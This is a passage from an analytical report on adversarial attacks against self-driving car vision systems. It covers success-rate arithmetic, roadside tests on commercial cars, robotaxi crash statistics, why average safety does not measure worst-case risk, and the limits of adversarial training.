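chance of a false sign appearing = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose an attack has 20 frames in which to work, and its success in each frame is independent of the others. An attack that hides a sign must succeed in every frame, so with a 90% success rate per frame it works 0.9²⁰ = 12% of the time. An attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed in only one frame, so with a 10% success rate per frame it works 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88% of the time. The first attack is nine times as likely as the second to succeed in a single frame, but about a seventh as likely to succeed overall.

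The team rescored attacks on research models using a more detailed version of these formulas, with a separate success rate for each distance. When the attacker had full access to the model, the success rate fell from 57% to 7% for the stickers and from 48% to 5% for FTE. SIB's success rate at hiding a sign fell from 87% to 45%, while the false-sign attack from the same paper scored 88%. When the researchers transferred the SIB attacks to other models, the rates were 12% for hiding signs and 64% for false signs.

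The number of moments depends on the car's speed:

n = d / (v × t),

where d is the distance over which the camera can read the sign, v is the speed and t is the shortest time the car needs to store it. At 5 mph, a car gets five times as many moments as at 25 mph. If it has 20 moments at the lower speed, it has only 4 at the higher one, and the hiding attack's chance of success rises from 12% to 0.9⁴ = 66%. The slow rooftop test therefore probably made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. A false sign would have the opposite problem, with its chance falling from 88% to 34%.

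These figures wrongly assume that the moments are independent. Consecutive frames show nearly the same sign in the same light, so an attack that works in one frame will probably work in the next. In the extreme case where an attack either works at all 20 moments or fails at all of them, hiding succeeds 90% of the time and the false sign 10%, the same as their per-frame rates. Success also varies with distance. An attack could average 90% by always working at 18 of the 20 moments and never at the other two, but it would then never hide the sign at all 20. The three rooftop runs agreed in all 30 combinations, so their results look more like outcomes fixed by the pattern and the car than like 20 independent trials.

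Memory can't fully explain the cars' resistance either. C1 resisted all six patterns without remembering signs, while C2 remembered signs and was the only car the attacks fooled. Perhaps C1's detector differs more from the two surrogate models, but nobody outside the company can check.

### Tests of whole driving systems

Later researchers have increasingly tested attacks with the whole system running. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the 2023 stop-sign result as a reason to test on physical hardware. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) feeds attacked images to complete driving agents in the CARLA simulator and scores them by how much of the route they finish and how often they leave their lane. It also points out that researchers don't yet know which parts of an agent keep it driving safely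 under attack.

End-to-end systems may lack the separate tracker that protected the simulated car from missed stop signs. *AD²* (2026), which also used CARLA, found that end-to-end agents drove significantly worse even when attackers disturbed only some of the camera frames. A separate tracker might have compensated for those frames. The comparison is suggestive at best, because these attacks changed the camera image, while the stop-sign attacks changed an object in the scene.

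*Beyond Crash* (2026) describes a more ambitious attack, meant to lead a car to a destination the attacker chooses while it seems to drive normally. The attacker would have to control the car's errors over a long drive, so this is a severe test of whether those errors persist. The physical experiments used a small model car on two indoor tracks, conditions very different from those a commercial vehicle meets in traffic.

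The clearest evidence of wrong manoeuvres in full-size vehicles comes from attacks that make the car detect an obstacle that isn't there, such as the projected checkerboard and the projected pedestrian. This is consistent with the calculation for false signs, because one brief false detection can be enough to trigger a wrong manoeuvre.

### Robust, or not yet targeted?

One reading of the rooftop study is that commercial sign readers are robust. The cars resisted 28 of 30 combinations, including every attack on speed-limit signs, and three of the four cars resisted every attack. The team estimates that the brands it tested account for about a third of the US market for such systems. Someone who copies a pattern from a research paper and sticks it on a sign will most likely achieve nothing. This is useful to know because careless vandals are probably more common than skilled attackers.

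The reading is much weaker as a claim about skilled attackers. C2 failed completely against two methods published in 2018 and 2019. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars, which their analysis found to be the harder kind, and Ma and colleagues later fooled two production vehicles with pictures that the cars took for signs. The rooftop test also left out the attack that Wang, Luo and colleagues had redesigned for the whole car, the one method built to overcome the weakness that had made earlier stop-sign attacks fail. It was omitted because nobody had shown that it transfers to other models.

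The other explanation is that commercial systems have resisted these attacks because nobody designed the attacks for them. The jump from zero to about 70% in simulation supports this, since only the attack changed and the simulated car stayed the same. But the attackers in the simulation knew the detector's parameters, which an attacker on the street doesn't. That attacker could still buy or rent the same model of car, test patterns on it one by one and keep any that work. Of the six patterns tried on C2, two worked. The 6.67% average applies to somebody who chooses a car and a pattern at random, which a determined attacker has no reason to do.

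The second reading fits the evidence better, but it is still partly conjecture, because C1 might resist a targeted attack as well as it resisted the copied ones. To find out, a team would have to tune patterns against one commercial car for weeks, test false signs as well as hidden ones, and drive at normal road speeds. The car would also have to brake for signs by itself, so that the team could record whether it stops.

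## Why average performance does not measure safety under attack

The rooftop tests gave an average over 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern, but an attacker needs only one combination that works. Crash statistics have the same limitation because they average over the situations that cars happen to meet, whereas an attacker chooses the situation. A fleet with an excellent safety record may still fail every time it meets one particular pattern.

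### Average loss and worst-case loss

In its simplest form, the loss L(f(x), y) is 1 if the car handles a situation wrongly and 0 if it handles it correctly. Let D be the distribution of situations, meaning how often each kind occurs where the car drives. Then

average loss = average of L(f(x), y) over situations (x, y) drawn from D.

If a failure counts as a loss of 1 and a success as 0, the average loss is the failure rate, which a company can estimate by driving many miles and counting the failures.

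For the worst-case loss, let A(x) be the set of inputs that the threat model allows an attacker to create from the scene x. Then

worst-case loss at x = largest value of L(f(x′), y) for any x′ in A(x).

The distribution D doesn't appear in this formula, so any input the attacker can create counts in full, even if it would almost never occur by chance.

A detector's average loss can be almost zero even when its worst-case loss is the highest possible. Suppose a stop sign has 30 spots, each either clean or dirty. A person can read the sign under all 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) possible patterns, and a detector can read it under all but one. If each spot is equally likely to be clean or dirty, and a misreading counts as a loss of 1, the average loss is about one in 1.07 billion. An attacker with 30 small stickers can produce any pattern, including the one the detector misreads, so the worst-case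 loss is 1. An engineer who tested the detector on a million randomly dirty signs would have a 99.9% chance of seeing no failure.

A low average failure rate limits how often failures occur by chance, but not how easily someone can find or reproduce the inputs that cause them. The same is true outside driving. Go programs that play better than any human have lost to opponents trained to exploit them.

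### The record of a robotaxi fleet

The strongest evidence of good average performance comes from Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes in those miles, regardless of who was at fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

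| Type of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |

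Waymo shows its own intervals only as bars on charts. The intervals in the table come from applying a standard method for rare events to the crash counts, treating the human rate as exact. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value 95% of the time, if the miles are a fair sample. The interval for serious crashes is wide because it is based on only three crashes. That count could rise, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report.

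The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles on surface streets, and Waymo weights them towards the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury crash rate, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

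The comparison group is the average driver, which includes drunk, tired and distracted ones, so the figures don't show how Waymo compares with a careful, sober driver. Waymo's cars also travel empty some of the time, which leaves fewer people to be hurt, but this can't explain much of the difference. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes.

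Waymo has an interest in these results, but an independent study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found similar ones. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of crashes that companies had to file with the federal government from 2021 to 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They did this because robotaxi companies had to report even a light touch, which human drivers rarely do. They resolved disagreements by discussion, but such judgements are subjective, and the study relies on Waymo's own mileage figures.

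Carrier Management (2026) reports 64 driverless Waymo crashes of this kind in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

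Insurance claims do not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than among the overall driving population. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%, when the study compared Waymo only with recent cars that have modern driver assistance.

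Three kinds of data with different weaknesses agree, which is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the surface streets where they operate. The evidence doesn't yet cover deaths alone, for which Waymo considers its mileage too small, or snow, which rarely falls in its five areas. The miles include any deliberate interference the cars met, so attacks at the rate they actually occurred still left the crash rate well below the human one.

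### What a record without failures proves

Some kinds of failure may never have occurred in all those miles. If a failure happens at random with a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when rn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. After n miles without a failure, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that

r < 3 / n.

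If a fleet has driven 100 million miles without a particular kind of failure, the rate of that failure is probably below 3 per 100 million miles, though it need not be zero. Statisticians call this estimate the rule of three.

The upper bound on a crash rate depends on how many miles the cars have driven, as Waymo's figures for individual cities show. In Los Angeles, Waymo's cars had no crash with a serious injury in 67.1 million miles, so their rate is below 0.045 per million miles at 95% confidence. The human rate there is 0.15. Waymo's cars also had no such crash in Atlanta, but they had driven only 8.6 million miles there, so the bound is 0.35 per million miles. The human rate in Atlanta is 0.22, so Waymo's rate there could still be higher than that of human drivers.

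The rule holds only for miles drawn from the same distribution as the recorded ones, with a similar mix of streets, weather and road users, and the same software behavior. Waymo's comparison, for example, leaves out freeways. In November 2026, California barred its cars from freeways after several had entered active construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from cars driving in closed freeway lanes. But no number of miles on city streets could have put a bound on how often its cars would enter freeway construction zones.

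An attacker changes the distribution on purpose. If a certain pattern of stickers never appeared in the fleet's 271.3 million miles, n is zero for that pattern and the rule gives no bound.

### One pattern at a busy junction

Suppose a certain pattern always makes a car fail, but a fleet encounters it by chance only once in a billion miles. Waymo's cars drove about half a million miles a day in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a fleet would have one such failure about every five and a half years. The company would probably not know about the weakness, and if it did, it might reasonably decide to fix more common faults first.

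An attacker then puts the pattern at a junction that the fleet passes 500 times a day. The cars now fail 500 times a day, a million times as often as before:

before: 500,000 miles a day × 1 failure per 1,000,000,000 miles = 0.0005 failures a day

after: 500 passes a day × 1 failure per pass = 500 failures a day.

The software does not change when the attack begins, but the whole fleet's failure rate rises from one in a billion miles to one in a thousand. The earlier average was correct for the miles driven before the attack, but it did not measure how the software would perform under attack.

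The example is deliberately extreme. Few physical attacks work every time, and a failure might be a needless stop instead of a crash. If the attack worked on one pass in ten, it would still cause 50 failures a day. The company would notice fairly soon and could route its cars around the junction. If it did so after an hour, with even traffic through the day, about 21 cars would have failed if the attack worked every time. The harm therefore depends heavily on how quickly the company detects the attack, which the average failure rate doesn't measure either.

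### The same software in every car

Human drivers differ in eyesight, attention and experience, so one driver's mistake at that junction is weak evidence that the next will make it too. But cars that run the same software on the same sensors will usually respond to the same input in nearly the same way. Their failures are therefore correlated, and if one car fails at the junction, the others are much more likely to fail there too.

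Two groups of drivers or cars can have the same average failure rate but very different chances of all failing at once. If 500 human drivers each have an independent 1% chance of misreading an unusual sign, an average of five will misread it, and rarely more than ten. If 500 identical cars have a 1% chance that their shared software can't read the sign, the average is also five failures, but there is a 99% chance that no cars fail and a 1% chance that all 500 do. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results vary, is about 2 for the drivers and about 50 for the cars.

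Because failures are correlated across a fleet, an attacker who finds a pattern that fools one car can expect it to fool most of the others, and can rehearse on one car without going near the rest. The correlation also means that a thousand cars passing the same junction give the company much less evidence than a thousand independent tests would.

Correlated faults can also occur without an attacker. The federal road safety regulator is investigating nearly 3,000 Waymo cars over incidents in which they passed stopped school buses. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo released a software update meant to prevent them, so the whole fleet appears to have had the same inadequate fix.

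Shared software also has an advantage, because a good repair reaches every car. One of Waymo's two November recalls concerned junctions where a police officer directs traffic by hand, and the company had finished updating its cars about two weeks before it announced the recall. No one could retrain thousands of human drivers that quickly, but the company can fix only the weaknesses it knows about.

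### How close the errors are

The junction example assumes that a harmful pattern exists and that an attacker can find it. For small changes to a digital image, there is a mathematical reason to expect both. Ford and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) that a model that makes even a few errors on images with random noise added must also make errors on images very close to ordinary ones.

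Suppose each of an image's n pixel values receives independent noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose also that a flat boundary separates the correct outputs from the errors, and that the original image lies at distance d from it. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

Noise can move the image in n independent directions, but only one of them leads straight to the boundary. Movement in any other direction runs parallel to the boundary and brings the image no closer to an error. The part of the noise that points towards the boundary is itself normally distributed with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The model errs when this part exceeds d, so

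error rate = Φ(−d / σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(error rate).

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.1, which makes the image visibly grainy. If the model misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the boundary is 0.23 away. If it misclassifies only one copy in a million, Φ⁻¹ is −4.75 and the boundary is 0.48 away. Cutting the error rate in noise by a factor of 10,000 only about doubles the distance to the nearest error.

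Both distances are tiny compared with the noise. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so the typical length of the noise is σ√n, or about 0.1 × 388 = 39. Even for the model that errs once in a million, the nearest error is about 80 times closer than a typical noisy copy. If the attacker spread the change of 0.48 evenly over all the values, each would shift by about a third of one brightness level in an ordinary image file. The much larger noise is nearly always harmless because its random changes mostly cancel, as in the 10,000-pixel example.

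Testing with noise therefore can't establish that small, deliberately chosen changes are safe. For the nearest error to be at least 1 unit away, which is still only a fortieth of the typical noise length, the error rate in noise would have to be below about 8 in 10²⁴. By the rule of three, an engineer would need to test about 4 × 10²³ noisy images without an error to confirm that rate.

Real networks don't have perfectly flat boundaries, but a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to boundaries of any shape. It guarantees that if the error rate in noise is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(error rate) of an error. For a given error rate, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is largest when the boundary is flat.

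The theorem doesn't guarantee the same for the original image. If the errors formed a shell around it at a distance of about 39, noise could reach them quite often even though every smaller change was safe. If they formed a thin spike reaching close to the image, noise would rarely hit it, so the nearest error could be much closer than the formula predicts. The flat formula is therefore an estimate for the original image and a strict limit only for typical noisy ones.

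When Ford and colleagues tested models trained on noisy images, the models still misclassified many noisy versions of most images in CIFAR, a standard set of small photographs, so the errors did not come from just a few difficult images. This result concerns small changes spread over a whole digital image, so it has little bearing on stickers, which change a few pixels by a large amount. Still, it makes adversarial inputs hard to dismiss as an oddity of badly trained models, because any model with a measurable error rate in noise will have them.

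### Would anyone bother?

Such inputs can exist without anyone ever using them. Gilmer and colleagues objected in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that researchers often presented their work as security research without describing a plausible attacker. They argued that anyone studying an attack for security reasons should give at least one convincing example of a real system and somebody with a motive to attack it that way. They accepted that research should anticipate future threats, but wanted it to favour situations like those that occur in practice.

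This objection applies easily to driving. Somebody who wants a car to run a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it without computing anything, and somebody who wants to cause a crash can drop a brick from a bridge. If few people do these things, even fewer will optimise a sticker for the same purpose. The rooftop tests partly support the objection, since most of the copied patterns failed.

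One reply is that the simpler methods don't have the same effect. A missing stop sign also endangers human drivers, so somebody will probably report it. An altered sign that people can still read may affect only one company's cars, and the people who pass it have no reason to report it. An attacker who wants to harm that company, or to avoid attention, might prefer to alter the sign. This reply depends on how well the alteration is disguised, and many published patterns are conspicuous.

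Some attacks are also simple. The mirrors that made a car stop for its own reflection cost about $60, and the checkerboard that triggered emergency braking was a plain repeating pattern. The objection applies much more strongly to attacks that require weeks of computation and knowledge of the target model.

The activists who put cones on robotaxis in San Francisco had a clear motive, a realistic target and a method that worked on public streets, which is the kind of example Gilmer and colleagues asked for. The protest supports them on one point, because the activists chose the simplest means available, but it doesn't support relying on average performance. A cone would hardly ever end up on a car's bonnet by chance, yet it reliably stopped the cars when people put it there. Crash statistics would not include these stops, since a car that stands still without being hit has not crashed.

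The number of recorded attacks is also uncertain evidence of how many have occurred, because many would leave no trace. An investigator who found that a car had braked for nothing might reasonably attribute the braking to an ordinary perception error.

Crash records don't support the claim that computed stickers are a major cause of injuries on today's roads, so the objection is sound against any such claim. But the objection is about how likely an attack is, and a low likelihood today doesn't reduce the damage an attack would do.

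### Weighting the average by the likelihood of attack

One way to take both into account is to include attacks in the average. If p is the share of miles on which an attack occurs, then

expected loss = (1 − p) × loss without an attack + p × loss under attack.

This is the right measure for deciding whether a fleet makes the roads safer overall, provided that someone can estimate p and that p stays fairly stable. Waymo's cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than expected in 271.3 million miles, or about one fewer per 5 million miles. At half a million miles a day, that is one serious crash avoided every ten days, or about 37 a year. Attacks would have to cause about that many serious crashes a year before the fleet became as dangerous as human drivers, even if nobody ever attacked the human drivers.

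In the junction example, the cars would fail 5,000 times in ten days. If one failure in 5,000 caused a serious crash, an attack that nobody stopped would cancel the fleet's advantage. If the company stopped it after a day, it would cause a tenth of a serious crash on average and hardly affect the year's total. On these figures, it would be unreasonable to keep the cars off the road just because an attack could succeed.

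An insurer could use the same weighted average to set a premium for ordinary vandalism, because vandalism affects different cars at different times and the insurer can estimate its frequency from past claims. The average would be less reliable for an attack on shared software, since one newly discovered attack could lead to hundreds of claims in a day. The insurer would need enough money in reserve for the worst day as well as the average one.

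The weighted average is a poor guide to choosing a defence because p, unlike the frequency of rain, depends on attackers' choices. Attackers choose methods that work, so a weakness that nobody exploits this year may be widely exploited once someone publishes it. A defence also changes which methods they choose. Suppose 90% of attackers use stickers, 10% use projected light, and both methods always succeed. A filter that stops every sticker attack would cut successful attacks by 90% if attackers kept to their methods, but it would not reduce them at all if the sticker users switched to projected light.

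## Why training against known attacks does not cover new ones

A company could retrain a self-driving system's network on attacked images until it reads them correctly, a method called adversarial training. This works fairly well against the attacks used in training but is much less reliable against others. In some experiments, training harder against one attack made a network weaker against the rest.

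### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training adds an attack to every round of ordinary training:

1. The program takes a batch of training images with their correct labels, such as photographs of stop signs.
2. It attacks each image, usually by projected gradient descent, to find the change within a set limit that most increases the current network's loss.
3. It computes the loss on the altered images, still using the correct labels.
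4. It adjusts the network's parameters to lower this loss.

The program repeats these steps with the next batch. It has to compute new attacks each time, because a change that fooled the network before an update may not fool it afterward. A ten-step attack needs ten gradient calculations before the one that updates the network, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

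With θ for the network's parameters and S(x) for the set of altered versions of image x that the attack may use, adversarial training tries to

minimise over θ the average, over all training images, of [the largest L(f(x′), y) for any x′ in S(x)].

The part in brackets is the worst-case loss from the previous section, and training minimises it in the usual way. If S(x) contains only x, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

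The designer chooses S(x), the set of altered versions of image x that training covers, before training begins. A common choice allows each colour value to change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. For an image of a stop sign, S(x) then includes every version with changes that small, but it excludes any version with a black sticker on the white lettering, because the sticker changes some values by more than 200. The network could misread every sign with such a sticker without increasing the training loss.

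Designers define S(x) using simple mathematical limits or a list of particular attacks. They might want it to include every image that a person would still read as a stop sign, but nobody can write down that set in a form that a program could search.

### Testing on attacks left out of training

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested how far protection against one type of change extends to others. They used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and attacks of five types. Three of these limit the change to the colour values in different ways:

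- L∞ limits the largest change to any single value, so the attack can spread faint changes over the whole image.
- L1 limits the sum of all the changes, so the attack can change a few values by a large amount.
- L2 limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is a compromise between the other two.

The fourth type alters the image in the compressed form used by JPEG files. The fifth, elastic deformation, shifts pixels slightly, as if the photograph were printed on rubber.

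When Kang and colleagues trained networks on strong elastic deformations, accuracy generally rose against strong deformations but fell against all other types of attack. They tested many sizes of each type, 32 attacks in all, so a poor choice of size is unlikely to explain the result.

Much the same team then built ImageNet-UA, a benchmark for attacks not used in a network's training (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*). The first version, by Kang and others, covered 48 adversarially trained models and eight types of attack, adding fog, snow and a stripy texture called Gabor noise to the earlier five. The attacker adjusts each of these to cause as many errors as possible, so the fog is much more harmful than ordinary fog of the same density.

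Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so accuracy alone doesn't show how much a network loses by not having trained on an attack. The first version therefore used a score called UAR, for Unforeseen Attack Robustness:

UAR = 100 × (the model's average accuracy under the attack) / (the average accuracy of models trained on that attack).

If a network averages 30% accuracy under fog, and networks trained on fog average 60% over the same range of attack sizes, its unforeseen attack robustness (UAR) for fog is 50. According to OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a score near 100 means the network does about as well as one trained against that attack.

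The researchers trained networks against L∞ changes of increasing size, then tested them on L∞ attacks and on six types of attack the networks had not been trained on.

| Largest change to a colour value in training | UAR on L∞ attacks | Mean UAR on six unforeseen attacks | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 255 | 72.1 | 42.3 | 83.9% |
| 32 of 255 | 88.1 | 31.8 | 70.8% |

The network in the second row had become weaker against the other attacks and worse at ordinary images, but a company that tested only L∞ attacks would choose it and think it had improved its security. The loss of ordinary accuracy probably explains only part of the weakness, since that accuracy fell by about 16% of its starting value and the mean unforeseen score fell by about 25%. The researchers think the network fitted itself too closely to the changes it was trained on.

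In an example from OpenAI, training against L∞ changes at first improved a network's resistance to L1 changes too, and began to reduce it only when the training became more severe. Both networks in the table also did much better on the unforeseen attacks than an ordinary network, whose mean score was 14.0. Training against L2 changes did better still, with a mean score of 50.7, and helped against every type except fog. Training against L∞ and L2 together took twice the computation and raised the score only to 50.9. Adversarial training helps against some attacks that it doesn't include, but 50.9 is only about half of what training on each attack would achieve.

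### One strong feature and many weak ones

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) constructed a simple task in which resisting one type of change makes a network vulnerable to another. Better training might keep a network from fitting too closely to one attack, but it cannot remove this trade-off.

Suppose a network has to tell stop signs from speed-limit signs using one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. The strong feature is +1 for a stop sign and −1 for a speed-limit sign, and it is right 95% of the time. Each weak feature averages +0.02 for a stop sign and −0.02 for a speed-limit sign, but varies randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 1. One weak feature is almost useless by itself, but the sum of all 10,000 is above zero for 97.7% of stop signs, because it averages 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 with a standard deviation of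 √10,000 = 100.

An attacker can lower every weak feature of a stop sign by 0.04 with a small, spread-out change. That is only a twenty-fifth of a feature's normal variation, but it moves the average sum from 200 to −200, so a network that relies on the weak features will be wrong 97.7% of the time. The strong feature only falls from 1 to 0.96, so a network that relies on it is barely affected.

An attacker who makes a concentrated change can lower the strong feature by 2, from +1 to −1, which makes a network that relies on it wrong 95% of the time. The same total change would lower the sum of the weak features by only 2, from an average of 200, so it hardly affects a network that relies on them.

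Combining the strong and weak features doesn't help. If an attacker reverses the strong feature of a stop sign, that feature indicates a speed-limit sign while the weak features still indicate a stop sign. Raising all the weak features of a speed-limit sign by 0.04 produces the same combination. The two kinds of altered sign are statistically identical, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Tramèr and Boneh proved that every classifier has an error rate of at least 50% when averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than calling every sign a stop sign.

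A similar result has been proved for spread-out changes and small shifts or rotations of the image. A network can resist a shift by ignoring the places where the strong feature might move, but it then has to rely on the weak features.

A sticker resembles the concentrated change, and faint noise over the whole sign resembles the spread-out one. But real signs are more complicated than this task, and Tramèr and Boneh say that results for such simple data do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. People can read a stop sign with a sticker on it or under faint noise, so a real sign must contain enough information to be recognized in either case. The proof helps explain why current networks, which often rely on superficial patterns, face a trade-off, but it is weaker evidence about what a better network could do.

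The trade-off was much milder on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. A network trained only on L∞ changes classified 71.0% of images correctly under that attack, but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose either L∞ or L1 for each image. Tramèr and Boneh then trained a network on whichever of the two attacks increased its loss more on each image. With the attacker again free to choose, this network classified 61.1% correctly, not far below the 66.2% that would be possible without a trade-off. Adding a known attack to the training therefore works fairly well, at least with two types.

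Adversarial training worked less well with three types of attack. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, separate networks could each resist one of the L∞, L1 and L2 attacks, but a network trained on all three was right only about half the time when attacked. This was partly because training had masked the network's gradients, so the attacks used in training no longer found its weaknesses. The computation needed for training also grows in proportion to the number of attack types.

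An attacker can also combine known attacks. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against both L∞ changes and small rotations and shifts, but not against mixtures of the two. Its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one type, but only 56.0% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both. On the handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6% in the same comparison. A designer who wanted to cover every pair from ten attack types would have 45 pairs to consider, before varying the strength of each attack.

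### When protection extends to unseen attacks

Protection is certain to carry over to a new attack when every image the attacker can produce is already in the training set S(x), because the attacker then can't cause a higher loss than the worst case in S(x). For example, a network that resists changes of up to 8 in each colour value will resist changes of up to 4 at least as well.

For an attacker who can do more than this, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, derived a limit on how much worse the loss can become. They treat the network as two parts. The first part, h, turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and the second turns the features into an answer. Let T(x) be the set of images that the attacker can actually produce, which includes everything in S(x) and more. The variation of h is

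V(h, T) = the average, over all images, of the largest distance between h(x₁) and h(x₂) for any x₁ and x₂ in T(x).

The bound is then

loss under T − loss under S ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T),

where σ limits how fast the answer can change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the answer. An attack changes the answer only by changing the features, so if nothing in T can move the features far, nothing in T can raise the loss much. If ρ × σ is 1, the loss under the trained attacks is 0.5 and the variation is 0.2, the loss under the unseen attacks is at most 0.7. If the variation is 20, the bound is 20.5, which tells a designer practically nothing.

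Designers can't calculate V(h, T), because they don't know what the attacker will do. They can calculate V(h, S), the variation over the attacks they train on. To make use of it, they need what Dai and colleagues call an expansion function, a rule s such that

V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S))

for every network they might train, and s shrinks to zero as V(h, S) does. Making the features steadier under the known attacks will then also limit how far the unknown ones can move them.

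Such a rule exists for some similar types of change. If h is linear and T allows changes twice as large as S does, the variation doubles. Dai and colleagues proved that a rule also connects L∞, L2 and other limits on pixel changes, provided h is linear and no direction of change affects the features vastly more than another. But no rule exists if the designer trains only on unaltered images, because the variation over a single image is zero for every network and so can't be used to predict how the network will respond to an attack.

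Dai and colleagues don't know whether such a rule exists for neural networks in general, and they acknowledge that the bound can be loose. They measured the variation of hundreds of saved versions of a CIFAR-10 network under L∞ and L2 changes, and in every comparison a straight line with a fairly small slope was enough to relate the two. This result is encouraging for different limits on pixel changes but gives little evidence about stickers, because a network's features might stay steady under faint noise and still change a lot when a sticker is added.

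The same study gives an example of how much the similarity between known and new attacks matters. A network trained on L2 changes was right 66.7% of the time under that attack. Its accuracy was almost the same, at 66.5%, when the attacker could also recolour the image, but fell to 0.8% when the attacker could instead warp the image slightly. The training included neither recolouring nor warping. One possible reason for the difference is that mild recolouring changes each pixel only a little, whereas warping can completely change the colour of a pixel at the edge of an object.

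Dai and colleagues turned the bound into a training method by adding the variation over known attacks to the quantity that training minimises. This raised the network's accuracy under warping from 0.8% to 34.4%, even though the training still contained no warped images. When the attacker could use any of the attacks in the test, accuracy rose from 0.3% to 11.8%, which is still far from secure. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.5% to 85.2%, and from 85.9% to 72.7% for a larger network trained against L∞ changes.

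### Larger models and more data

Kaufmann later led a new version of ImageNet-UA with eighteen new attacks. Some overlay wood grain, coloured polygons or snowflakes on the image, and others make it look pixelated or like a corrupted file. The main test uses eight attacks and reports the average accuracy under them. These percentages aren't comparable with the earlier UAR scores, which measure accuracy relative to that of a model trained on the attack.

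| Model | Training | Unaltered images | Average under eight attacks | Worst of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, an older standard network | Ordinary | 76.1% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, L∞ | 54.5% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, L2 | 56.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ViT-base, a newer network | Adversarial, L∞ | 76.8% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | Ordinary, with extra images | 87.3% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
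| DINOv2 ViT-large | Large-scale training, mostly without labels | 86.1% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

DINOv2 had the highest average without any adversarial training, and it was much more accurate than the adversarially trained networks on unaltered images. ConvNeXt-V2-large did better than either adversarially trained ResNet-50, although it was wrong on every image under the standard L∞ attack. Testing only that attack would have suggested that it had no robustness.

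Model size accounts for some of this progress. Among ConvNeXt-V2 models, average accuracy under attack rose from 9.8% with 29 million parameters to 14.9% with 89 million and 19.1% with 198 million. The training method seems to matter about as much, since the previous generation, ConvNeXt-V1, reached 10.6% with 198 million parameters. But ConvNeXt-V2 both learns first from images without labels and has a different internal layer, so it is hard to say which change helped more.

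More data also helped, though the evidence is less clear. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues compared adversarial training on the original photographs with training on a set a thousand times larger, generated by another model. Average accuracy under the unforeseen attacks rose from 41.5% to 51.5%. But the network with more data was also trained against changes half as large, so the extra images may not explain the whole gain.

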